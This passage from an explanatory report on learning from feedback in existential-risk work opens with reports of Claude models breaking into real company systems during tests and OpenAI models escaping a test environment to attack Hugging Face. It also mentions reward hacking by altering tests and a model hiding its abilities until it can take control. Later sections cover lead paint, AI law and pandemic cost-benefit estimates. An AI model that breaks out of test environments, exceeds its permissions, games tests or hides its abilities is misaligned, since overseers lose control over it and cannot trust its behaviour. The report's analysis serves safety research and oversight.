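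Opus 4.7 had little trouble recognising a real company, but it assumed it had permission. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might have prevented Opus 4.7's break-in, but preventing Mythos 5's would also have required changing the model.

Anthropic has made changes of both kinds. Its pre-release tests now include exercises with no permitted solution, and it is adding much longer tasks and some that involve several models. It asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved and is sealed off, and to tell the model what it must not do. Earlier instructions only described the setup. Anthropic is also expanding training in which a model faces an impossible task and is rewarded only for accepting failure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is independently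 investigating the break-ins.

Finding the incidents took a lot of work. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity for the first disclosure and missed some that mattered. A wider search of 481 million records, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, found no further cases as serious. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August.

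### Feedback that redirects research and money

The break-ins raised urgent questions for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works, but now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

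One reason Lindsey gives is that investigating an incident often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. The complete account has also proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it in monitoring. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

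Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it can measure its progress. The team thinks interpretability is good at suggesting why a model did a particular thing but poor at giving complete or precise explanations. So it would rather establish whether a particular harmful act came from malice or confusion than try to prove that a model is safe in general.

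Both teams responded sensibly to what they had learned, but quick feedback can also draw researchers towards questions with quick answers. A complete account of how models work might be more useful for much stronger systems than a tool that helps with this year's incidents, but a team that wants results within 18 months will give up on such an account sooner. That is a loss only if the account was achievable, and Anthropic's team had tried for years before it changed course.

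According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. It had decided that better AI was making safety experiments more tractable, and that researchers now lacked money and people more than useful approaches.

This is partly because today's models do things that researchers once had to imagine. When Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015, no language model could break into a company's computers, so researchers couldn't study what led a model to do so. Its early grants went mostly to training people and starting research centres, which "felt highly speculative at the time".

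One of those grants was $250,000 in 2019 for a summer programme, now called MATS, whose first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. The grant helped the field grow, but a larger field doesn't necessarily lower the risk of catastrophe.

### Gains in ordinary products

Safety research that also improves ordinary products would pass the medium evidence bar described earlier, and several kinds seem to qualify. A coding assistant that alters the test to hide a fault is of little use to customers, so developers have a commercial reason to stop reward hacking. Amodei argues that businesses avoid AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability could help.

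Building products also helps researchers test whether their enthusiasm is justified. Google DeepMind's interpretability team likes projects whose success depends on people outside the field using the result. If nobody is using a tool for finding faults in models a year after its release, the tool probably wasn't finding many faults.

But a better product may just be a more capable one. More capable models follow instructions more accurately, which raises their scores on many tests labelled as safety tests. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Higher scores on such a benchmark are weak evidence of progress in safety research, because they would have risen anyway as models became more capable.

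Researchers can separate the effect of specific training from that of general capability by training different versions of the same model. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through its reinforcement learning, when its average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2. The released version improved to 4.1 by the end of training, while a version given more training in accepting failure improved to 2.8. Both started from the same model, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain the gap.

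An earlier decision about the same model shows how product feedback can mislead. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early environments of this kind and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now thinks removing the environments was a mistake.

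Leaving the environments out was reasonable by an ordinary standard of evidence. Anthropic had almost no data showing that they helped, and some weak signs that they made the model lazy. Later experiments suggested that the environments were not particularly responsible for the laziness, and that leaving them out probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. Clear evidence on usability arrived quickly, while the evidence on safety was weak until after the break-ins. A developer that follows the clearer evidence will tend to make this mistake again. Anthropic says it won't accept the same compromise in more powerful models.

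### Whether the first attempt has to succeed

The central dispute is whether any of these lessons will still apply to AI much more capable than people. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that they may not. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody would survive if a superhuman system turned against people, so the first attempt to align one has to succeed.

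Researchers would have to prepare for that attempt by studying weaker systems, which could not have taken control even if they had tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but some faults appear only in space, where nobody can reach it to make repairs.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), instead assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not jump far ahead while the computing power and research effort behind it grow gradually. If this is right, developers can test their methods on each new model and discover which assumptions no longer hold. They only need to prepare for the next few steps and can leave much stronger systems until later.

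The two sides partly agree. Shah and colleagues accept that a single leap from chatbots to AI that made all human work obsolete would very likely bring a major problem nobody had foreseen. Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence, which worry Yudkowsky and Soares most, to future work.

Small steps also help only if each failure along the way is small enough to survive. A river that rises a centimetre at a time can still flood a town suddenly once it tops the levee. AI could likewise improve smoothly until a model was able to stop people from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares could then be right about the first attempt even though approximate continuity held.

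### Evidence that could tell between them

Researchers can look for jumps in capability by comparing what models can do with the computing power and research effort used to build them. Calendar time is the wrong comparison, because Shah and colleagues allow for very rapid progress if AI starts to do most of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. The first and last would help researchers look for jumps. A jump in capability without a matching rise in computing power or research effort would be evidence against the assumption behind Google DeepMind's plan.

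Measuring AI progress is getting harder. METR measures it by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Coefficient Giving reports that METR is struggling to continue this work because models now complete too many of its tasks. If every model already scored near the top, a jump in ability could go unnoticed.

A more direct test is to predict how well a safety method will work on the next model and then check. The results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's tests had rated Mythos 5 about as well behaved as its predecessor, but it was the worst of eight models in the rebuilt exercise, a surprise within a single generation. Still, the failure was survivable, researchers found training that seems to reduce it, and the next models were better.

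A short run of successes would be weak evidence, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger. To be 95% confident that a method's chance of failing on each new generation is below 5%, researchers would need 59 successes in a row. Even that calculation assumes that the step to a superhuman system is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Researchers would learn more from how a method fails than from how often it succeeds. They can imitate the problem of supervising a superhuman system by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, and then widen the gap in ability between them. If supervision gets gradually worse as the gap grows, developers should be able to anticipate failure, as Google DeepMind's plan requires. If it works well up to a point and then suddenly fails, Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument.

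A good explanation of why a method works would help most, since it could justify trusting the method in untested conditions, as chemistry did for predictions about the ozone layer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches to AI safety might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they doubt these will be ready in time. They think it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030.

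Learning from small steps also takes time, even without jumps. Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months later, when it already knew that three other Claude models had broken into real systems. Pauses like those of 2026 could give developers longer to learn from one model before they train the next, and better monitoring could reveal failures sooner. If failures become more serious with each generation, developers may not get many small ones to learn from.

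## How much policy change and disaster preparedness can learn in advance

People who work on policy learn more slowly than researchers who experiment on AI models, because nobody can rerun a vote in parliament to see what would have happened without a campaign. They also have more to find out, since a campaign for a safety law reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it helps bring the law about, people obey the law, and obeying it makes a catastrophe less likely.

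Interviews and documents can suggest whether a campaign caused a law, and inspectors can check whether companies comply with it. To learn whether compliance reduces the harm the law targets, someone has to measure that harm or a good proxy for it.

Announcements of policy success often report only that a law passed. Coefficient Giving says its grantees "led the charge" on recent housing reforms in New York and California, which it expects to enable hundreds of thousands of homes. It doesn't estimate how likely the reforms were without those grantees, and homes the reforms permit may not be built.

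### Lead paint in Malawi

Work on lead paint shows how much campaigners can learn when the harm is not an existential risk. Lead permanently damages children's brains. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity founded in 2020, presses governments to limit lead in paint and helps manufacturers replace it.

LEEP began in Malawi, where a national standard already prohibited lead in paint but nobody enforced it. The charity tested paint from all the main brands, found high levels of lead and took the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards. According to LEEP, officials called the study a "wake up call" and said they had not enforced the standard because they didn't know that local paint contained lead. They then began monitoring.

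This is unusually good evidence that a campaign made a difference. LEEP removed a specific obstacle, officials confirmed this, and LEEP knew of nobody else working on the problem. It is much less clear how long Malawi would otherwise have waited. LEEP assumes it brought enforcement forward by eight years, but calls that figure a guess.

Manufacturers' compliance is easier to check. In September 2023 LEEP and the Bureau bought 20 cans of paint in Blantyre. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* estimates that the market share of brands selling lead paint had fallen from about 67% in 2021 to 24%. Most of the fall came from one brand with about 45% of the market. Its red paint had contained 17,000 parts per million of lead, and the new test detected none. Lead levels had risen in some smaller brands, including one whose yellow paint went from 760 to 9,600 parts per million.

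LEEP had predicted that the market share of brands breaking the rule would fall by 53%, and it fell by about 64%. The market shares are rough estimates that LEEP made by talking to manufacturers and shopkeepers. LEEP also checked its own work, although a laboratory test is less open to wishful thinking than the colour wheel used in the chlorine programme.

LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that a later study found brands using lead-based ingredients had only 4% of the market, down from 89% in 2021 (a higher starting figure than the earlier study gave). Yet the share of the market over the recommended limit had risen from 35% in 2024 to 48%. Two large manufacturers had stopped using lead ingredients, but their paint was still contaminated and exceeded the limit by roughly 10 to 100 parts per million, compared with thousands in 2021. Someone who counted only violations would conclude that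 the problem in Malawi was getting worse, although its paint contained far less lead.

LEEP has not measured how much healthier Malawi's children are as a result. In its first model, it assumed that paint causes 20% of their lead exposure, a figure it reached by lowering an American estimate of 70%. On that assumption, LEEP estimated that saving a year of healthy life, or achieving an equivalent gain in income, would cost $14. If enforcement came five years sooner rather than eight, the cost would be $18. If paint causes only 5% of exposure, it would be $48. *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, attributes about 7.5% of lead's economic burden to paint, with a range of 2% to 15%.

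The weakest part of LEEP's case is the link between paint and children's health, not its claim to have caused the change. The programme looks cheap even at $48, since LEEP estimates that achieving the same benefit by giving cash to poor families costs $836. LEEP later modelled 13 countries together and estimated a cost of $4.49, with a 90% range from $0.78 to $12.93, but it describes that model as "mostly predictive".

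Traders in Bangladesh had been colouring turmeric with lead chromate, a yellow pigment. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers and officials ran a campaign in which they publicised the danger, tested spices in markets and penalised sellers. The share of market samples with detectable lead fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Among 15 workers tested at two turmeric mills, blood lead levels had typically dropped by 30% sixteen months after the campaign.

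Fifteen workers are a small sample, they had much more contact with the pigment than most people who eat turmeric, and there was no comparison group. But *Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration* reports lead chromate in turmeric in all 15 cities assessed in Bihar, a state in eastern India. This makes it less likely that the practice was simply dying out across the region.

The counts in LEEP's *2025 paint program metrics by country* (2026) show that few of its programmes get far enough for anyone to measure a result.

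| Stage | Programmes that have reached it |
|---|---|
| Work begun | 42 |
| Paint study completed | 33 |
| New regulation drafted | 10 |
| New regulation in place | 7 |
| Government reports enforcing the rules | 3 |
| Lead paint's market share down by more than 50% | 3 |
| Lead paint's market share down by more than 80% | 0 |

The drop from 42 to 3 is not a failure rate, because many of these programmes are young and 12 countries already had a regulation, but it does mean that the number of new laws is a poor measure of results. In Pakistan, which already had a regulation, the market share of brands selling lead paint fell from about 88% to 41% in three years, after 20 of them changed their ingredients.

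LEEP could also learn more about its own influence by testing paint in countries where it hasn't started work. If lead paint is disappearing there too, LEEP deserves less credit for the decline in countries where it does work. Campaigners for AI laws have far fewer comparable places to study.

### What happened under California's AI law

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It was a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

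Several people could claim to have caused California's SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says that the bill drew on recommendations from the governor's working group, which were written up by Bommasani and colleagues. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened it. A group that campaigned for the law would have to guess what the governor, the senator and the companies would have done without its campaign. It would also have to decide how much credit to take for similar laws in New York and Illinois, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 inspired.

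SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the state must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, so the public has not yet seen any.

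There are already doubts about compliance with California's AI safety law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, which may have violated the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could notice the missing assessments because the law makes companies publish their commitments, but a published assessment may still be poor.

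A more serious problem is that SB 53 leaves out some loss-of-control incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an incident that Anthropic later imitated in a simulation. Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not apply to the attack, which Wiener called a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that loss of control is reportable when it causes death or bodily injury. A company could therefore obey the reporting rule without ever telling the state about a break-in of this kind.

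When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, it relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bommasani and colleagues had already noted that existing powers might be enough to deal with some of the problems that incident reports reveal.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence that had not come out under SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

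No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that the company has published detailed reports on the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But if the state's numbers are right, anyone relying on public disclosures would have seen about a third of the incidents.

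Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request after the attack, having previously opposed SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to ensure it learns of serious incidents and to increase the number of people who can check companies' claims.

### European rules and embedded assessors

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026.

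Most of the leading Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is weak evidence that a company complies, and the fuller evidence is mostly confidential because signatories send their risk reports to the Commission's AI Office. The code defines a serious incident more broadly than California does and includes serious cyberattacks, so European officials might learn of a break-in that Californian officials would not hear about.

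Assessors embedded in a company can observe it more closely. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | Evidence it should produce | Main limit on what the public learns |
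|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Narrow definition of an incident; yearly totals only from 2027 |
| EU rules | Risk reports and incident reports | Most go only to officials |
| Assessors at Anthropic | Independent reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Independent reports within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |

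The assessors can look for incidents that a company missed or chose not to mention. They could also estimate how many nobody has found, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a company's own search finds 60 incidents and the assessors' separate search finds 40, including 30 that the company had also found. The company therefore found three-quarters of the assessors' incidents. If it found three-quarters of all incidents, there were 80 in total. The two searches together found 70, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

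That estimate assumes that incidents the company finds hard to detect are no harder than average for the assessors to detect. If both rely on the same monitoring system, both will miss whatever it fails to record, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. A company could also test its assessors by planting a harmless violation in its records, as Anthropic's researchers did when they gave a model a hidden objective for other teams to find.

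Both arrangements are voluntary and only weeks old. They can help show whether companies follow their own safety rules, which is valuable, but following those rules might not prevent a catastrophe.

### From fewer incidents to a lower risk

None of these measures has yet shown a fall in existential risk. LEEP tested the same brands of paint before and after its campaign, but nobody kept a reliable count of AI incidents before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous or that companies are reporting more honestly.

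The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. If companies run five times as many agents and each is half as likely to cause an incident, the total still rises to two and a half times what it was. Regulators would need a rate, such as incidents per million hours of agent activity, and would need to compare incidents of the same severity.

If serious incidents per hour fell by half at the companies a law covers but not at others, that would be good evidence that the law reduces ordinary accidents. To conclude that it also halves existential risk, one would have to assume that catastrophes have the same causes as these accidents. A rule that stops agents from accessing the internet without permission might do little about a model that deliberately hides its abilities until it can take control.

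In its work on lead paint, LEEP also doesn't directly measure the outcome it cares about, but researchers can eventually do so by testing children's blood.

### Asteroids and the value of a catalogue

Asteroid defence comes closest to having the evidence that other existential risk work lacks. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. By 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or about 93%. They can estimate how many are still missing by checking how many of the asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue, much as assessors could estimate the number of undiscovered incidents.

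Astronomers can calculate the path of each asteroid they find. If none of the catalogued asteroids will hit the Earth in the next century, most of the risk from large asteroids in that century disappears, because the danger came mainly from not knowing whether one would hit. Astronomers can also check their forecasts against new observations. In February 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, and further observations cut it to almost zero within days.

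NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. NASA's minimum for success was a 73-second change in the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit. The crash shortened that time, previously 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface gave the asteroid an extra push, so the total push was several times larger than that from the impact alone.

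Even this result doesn't carry over directly to the worst case. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, about 10 kilometres wide, would be roughly 300,000 times as heavy as Dimorphos if it were equally dense. A single spacecraft the size of the one that hit Dimorphos would barely move it. But engineers know how the required push grows with mass, so they can calculate much of what they can't test, and the surveys would probably give them a long warning.

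### Nuclear war and its near misses

People who try to prevent nuclear war have almost no tests of what works, and the record of near misses is hard to interpret. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the system. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

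A near miss could mean that war was very close or that the safeguards worked. Suppose historians agreed that there had been 20 serious near misses in the 80 years after 1945, none of which led to nuclear war. If each had carried a 14% chance of war, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 20. The record is therefore compatible with a chance of war anywhere from nearly zero to about 14% per near miss. At one near miss every four years, the annual risk would be between nearly zero and about 3.5%.

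The published estimates reflect this uncertainty. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's combination of expert and superforecaster estimates, which puts the risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, or about 32% over a century if the annual risk stayed constant. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate for a full-scale nuclear war is around 3% over a century. Not every nuclear war would be full-scale, but this difference in definition is probably too small to explain a tenfold gap.

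In arms control, too, knowing that countries comply with a treaty tells us little about whether it reduces risk. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each country up to 18 inspections of the other's nuclear forces a year. The inspections gave each side good evidence of whether the other was keeping to the limits, but not of whether the limits made war less likely. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Shulman and Thornley recommend nuclear measures such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, but acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects.

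Some parts of the system allow better feedback. Engineers can feed false warnings into a copy of an early-warning system and see how often operators catch them, and diplomats can test a hotline. These tests are worth doing because accidental war is one of the main dangers, but they provide little evidence about whether a leader in a real crisis would decide to attack.

### A pandemic calculation based on past frequency

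Pandemics fall between asteroids and nuclear war, because ordinary outbreaks happen often enough to learn from. Shulman and Thornley use this fact in a calculation that is separate from their main cost-benefit analysis and doesn't require estimating the chance of a global catastrophe.

They start with an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year. If *r* is the yearly risk, *f* the share of it that a programme removes and *L* the loss from one pandemic, then the programme is worth this much a year:

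*r* × *f* × *L*

A programme that removes a fifth of the risk cuts it by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 0.8%. This is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend would cost about $30 billion a year over a decade, so they narrowly pass a cost-benefit test.

Shulman and Thornley think a 20% cut "seems easily achievable". To see how much depends on that estimate, we can set the programme's value equal to its cost and solve for *f*. The table shows the share of the risk that the measures would have to remove to pay for themselves.

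| Yearly risk of a pandemic like COVID-19 | Loss of $16 trillion | Loss of $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 30% |
| 1% | 19% | 15% |
| 2% | 9% | 8% |

The $20 trillion estimate includes more deaths than Cutler and Summers assumed in October 2020. They assumed that 625,000 Americans would die, but more than 1.2 million did. At $7 million a life, the extra deaths add about $4 trillion to the loss. However, the American economy recovered faster than forecasters expected at the time, so $20 trillion may be too high.

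The yearly risk is less certain than "once a century" suggests. One event in a hundred years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.6% a year. At the lowest rate, even a programme that prevented every such pandemic would be worth only about $4 billion a year, whereas at the highest, removing less than 4% of the risk would be enough to justify the programme. Older pandemics help narrow the range, but travel, medicine and laboratories have changed since 1918.

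It would take about 14,000 years of counting pandemics to confirm, at odds of 20 to 1, that a programme had cut their number by 20%. But the formula gives the same result if the number stays the same and each pandemic is 20% less damaging. Researchers can study reductions in damage during smaller outbreaks, by checking whether a new vaccine arrives sooner or a better mask prevents more infections.

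### What ordinary disease can test

One approach is to look for new viruses in wastewater, as the Nucleic Acid Observatory would. Its researchers can measure how much of a known virus appears in sewage when a given share of a city is infected. They can also remove all influenza data from the software and test whether it still detects the virus. If infections double every four days, a warning two weeks earlier comes when there are about one-eleventh as many infections.

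These are good feedback loops for the detection system. But to estimate how much an earlier warning would reduce the risk of extinction, someone still has to guess how likely a catastrophic pandemic is, whether the system would detect it before doctors did, and how many deaths the extra time would prevent, given that governments might waste the two weeks.

Ultraviolet air cleaning shows how much smaller an effect can be in everyday use than in the laboratory. In a 2022 experiment led by Ewan Eadie, lamps of a type thought to be safe around people cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. A later randomised trial put germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were only 9% lower, with a range from 23% lower to 9% higher. In a second analysis of the same trial, they were about 12% lower.

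The two results don't contradict each other, because the lamps were different and residents could still infect each other in bedrooms or at close range. But a funder who had treated clean air as a proxy for fewer infections would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The trial cost little compared with fitting lamps in every public building, and its result suggests testing them in more rooms first.

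Preparedness scores can also mislead. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then had more deaths from COVID-19 than many countries ranked below them. A later analysis that accounted for older populations and uncounted deaths found that countries with higher scores generally had fewer excess deaths, though the United States was still a clear exception. The index may measure what a country could do, but not whether its leaders will do it or its people will cooperate.

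Exercises can reveal some of those weaknesses in advance. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic and concluded that it was not ready. Many of the recommended improvements were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later.

### Whether success against ordinary outbreaks carries over

A pathogen that could kill most of humanity would probably differ from COVID-19 in important ways. Rabies and septicaemic plague kill almost everyone who goes untreated, and Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why an engineered disease could not be both that deadly and very contagious. Someone could design it to evade existing vaccines or release it in many cities at once. It might also spread unnoticed, as HIV did for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981.

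Physical protection should carry over best to a new pathogen. A respirator filter catches particles of a given size whatever pathogen they contain, and engineers can test it without using a pathogen. Practice at making vaccines quickly would also help, but less reliably, because a new pathogen might resist every known approach. Asking people with symptoms to stay at home would fail against a disease that spreads for months before anyone feels ill.

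Coefficient Giving's plan for engineered pandemics combines protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that are harder for disease to spread in, detection that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen, and rapid development of medicines and vaccines. People can test all four on ordinary diseases, but they can't test how society would function under much greater strain. A trial in a flu season won't show whether power station workers would keep coming to work if a third of those infected were dying.

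If the measures are worth their cost against pandemics like COVID-19 alone, a government can fund them without deciding how well they would work against something worse. A donor who wants to prevent extinction has to estimate that effect. Suppose a programme makes ordinary pandemics 20% less damaging. If it also cut the existential risk from engineered pandemics by 20%, Ord's estimate of 3% over the century would fall by 0.6 percentage points. If it were only a tenth as effective against that risk, the estimate would fall by 0.06 points.

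Researchers can narrow that range a little by testing each measure on diseases that differ as much as possible. Measles spreads through the air, norovirus often through food and surfaces, and COVID-19 often before symptoms appear. A measure that works about equally well against all three deserves more trust against an unknown disease than one that works only against flu.

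## Whether a higher evidence bar brings the two sets of priorities together

According to the forum reply that described four levels of demand for evidence, a higher bar makes longtermists and neartermists more likely to choose the same projects. Considering problems, projects and spending separately helps to test that prediction.

Longtermists and neartermists can agree most easily on which problems matter. In *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, Hilton spreads Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century evenly over the years, which gives about 1 in 600 a year. That is roughly 30 times his figure for a person's yearly chance of dying of malaria. The comparison slightly overstates the risk of dying in an existential catastrophe, because Ord's estimate includes catastrophes that leave survivors. Still, a neartermist who accepts anything like these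 numbers should worry about the same dangers as a longtermist.

But a large problem can be expensive to reduce. The first critic to reply to Hilton accepts his comparison but doubts that preventing catastrophes would be more cost-effective than malaria nets if only present lives count. Even when both sets of priorities support the same projects, a longtermist government would spend much more on them than one that followed cost-benefit analysis.

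### Short plans and shared tools

Some of Hilton's arguments that long-term and near-term priorities agree are unrelated to evidence. He points out that planners rarely plan in detail beyond 10 to 25 years, because more distant plans tend to work badly. The best they can do for later centuries is to leave people 25 years from now in a strong position to make the next plan. Neartermists should also want a 25-year plan to leave the world in good shape, because someone with 75 years left to live will spend two-thirds of them after it ends.

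The objection is that the two sides would prepare the world differently. A neartermist might want to leave behind good hospitals and low public debt, while a longtermist might want refuges and a treaty on AI. This seems right, because people who plan for the same year can still have different goals for it.

Hilton also argues that a few tools may be powerful enough to be the best choice for both long-term and near-term priorities. The economist Tyler Cowen recommends economic growth for the sake of the long-run future, and Hauke Hillebrandt recommends it as the best way to help poor countries now. Hilton adds better science and better government decisions to the list.

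Critics answer that growth also speeds up dangerous technology. One commenter, Linch, notes that people cause almost all existential risk. So he starts from roughly even odds that more growth and science would reduce it, and leans towards thinking they would make it worse. Better forecasting has a similar drawback, because it helps governments pursue bad aims as well as good ones. Hilton mostly accepts this and says he has focused on narrower reforms, such as improving how governments manage risk.

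His best evidence is his own experience in British policy work. He helped build a coalition of people worried about extinction and people worried about problems like homelessness, all of whom thought government was too short-sighted. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, put government planning for risks such as pandemics high on its list of neartermist policy ideas. These are real cases of agreement on projects, but a coalition builder mostly works with people who have already found something to agree on, so his experience probably overstates how common such agreement is.

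Hilton calls his own case "a bit contrived" and expects the answer to depend on the person. A policymaker may find that one reform serves both aims, while a programmer may have to choose between AI safety research and a well-paid job that lets them give to a malaria charity.

### Why one option seldom comes top twice

Gregory Lewis gives a more general reason for doubt in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Eleanor should suspect that Oliver likes opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

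Two measures of value can be correlated even when different options score highest on each. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower. This is partly because champions specialise, and training for one event takes time from the other. It is also partly chance, since many people run almost as fast as the champion and one of them will usually throw further.

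Suppose scores on two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The same option comes top on both measures two-thirds of the time if there are two options, but only about 11% of the time if there are 100. Even with 100 options, the winner on one measure has an average score on the other that would beat about 90% of them. Lewis likewise thinks the best project for one cause will probably be pretty good for another.

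The best measures against air pollution and climate change can differ, even though the two problems have many of the same sources. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution about 15-fold but only halves carbon emissions. Taking sulphur out of diesel is one of the most effective ways to reduce air pollution but does little for the climate. Someone who chose climate projects by how much they cleaned the air would do some good but miss the best opportunities.

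Lewis also says a double winner is more likely if there are few options, if the two measures are closely related, or if a few options are far ahead of the rest. Hilton could appeal to the last condition, because he thinks some ways of doing good are vastly better than others. If one reform did a thousand times as much good as a typical project, it could easily rank first for both sides.

Longtermists might also follow near-term results because they have no better evidence. If someone picks the best of many options by any indicator, the expected gain over a typical option is proportional to the indicator's correlation with the options' true value, at least when everything follows a bell curve. Suppose long-run value has a correlation of 0.1 with direct guesses about it and 0.3 with near-term results. A longtermist would then expect to gain three times as much by picking the project with the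 best near-term results as by picking the one with the highest direct guess.

This is probably the best argument for real agreement, and Lewis accepts that a proxy measure can sometimes beat a direct estimate. But he complains that people who defend global poverty charities on these grounds rarely try to show that poverty is the best proxy available. If they took the long run seriously, they would also look for the poverty projects with the largest long-run effects, but they usually recommend the same ones as before. Nobody has measured either correlation, and for someone who is clueless about long-run effects, the one assumed to be 0.3 might even be negative.

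### Four projects on the ladder

The scores in the next table are invented to show how the evidence bar could change what each side chooses. For simplicity, the neartermist here holds the present-people view.

| Project | Highest bar it passes | Value to people alive now | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | Very strong | 10 | 2 |
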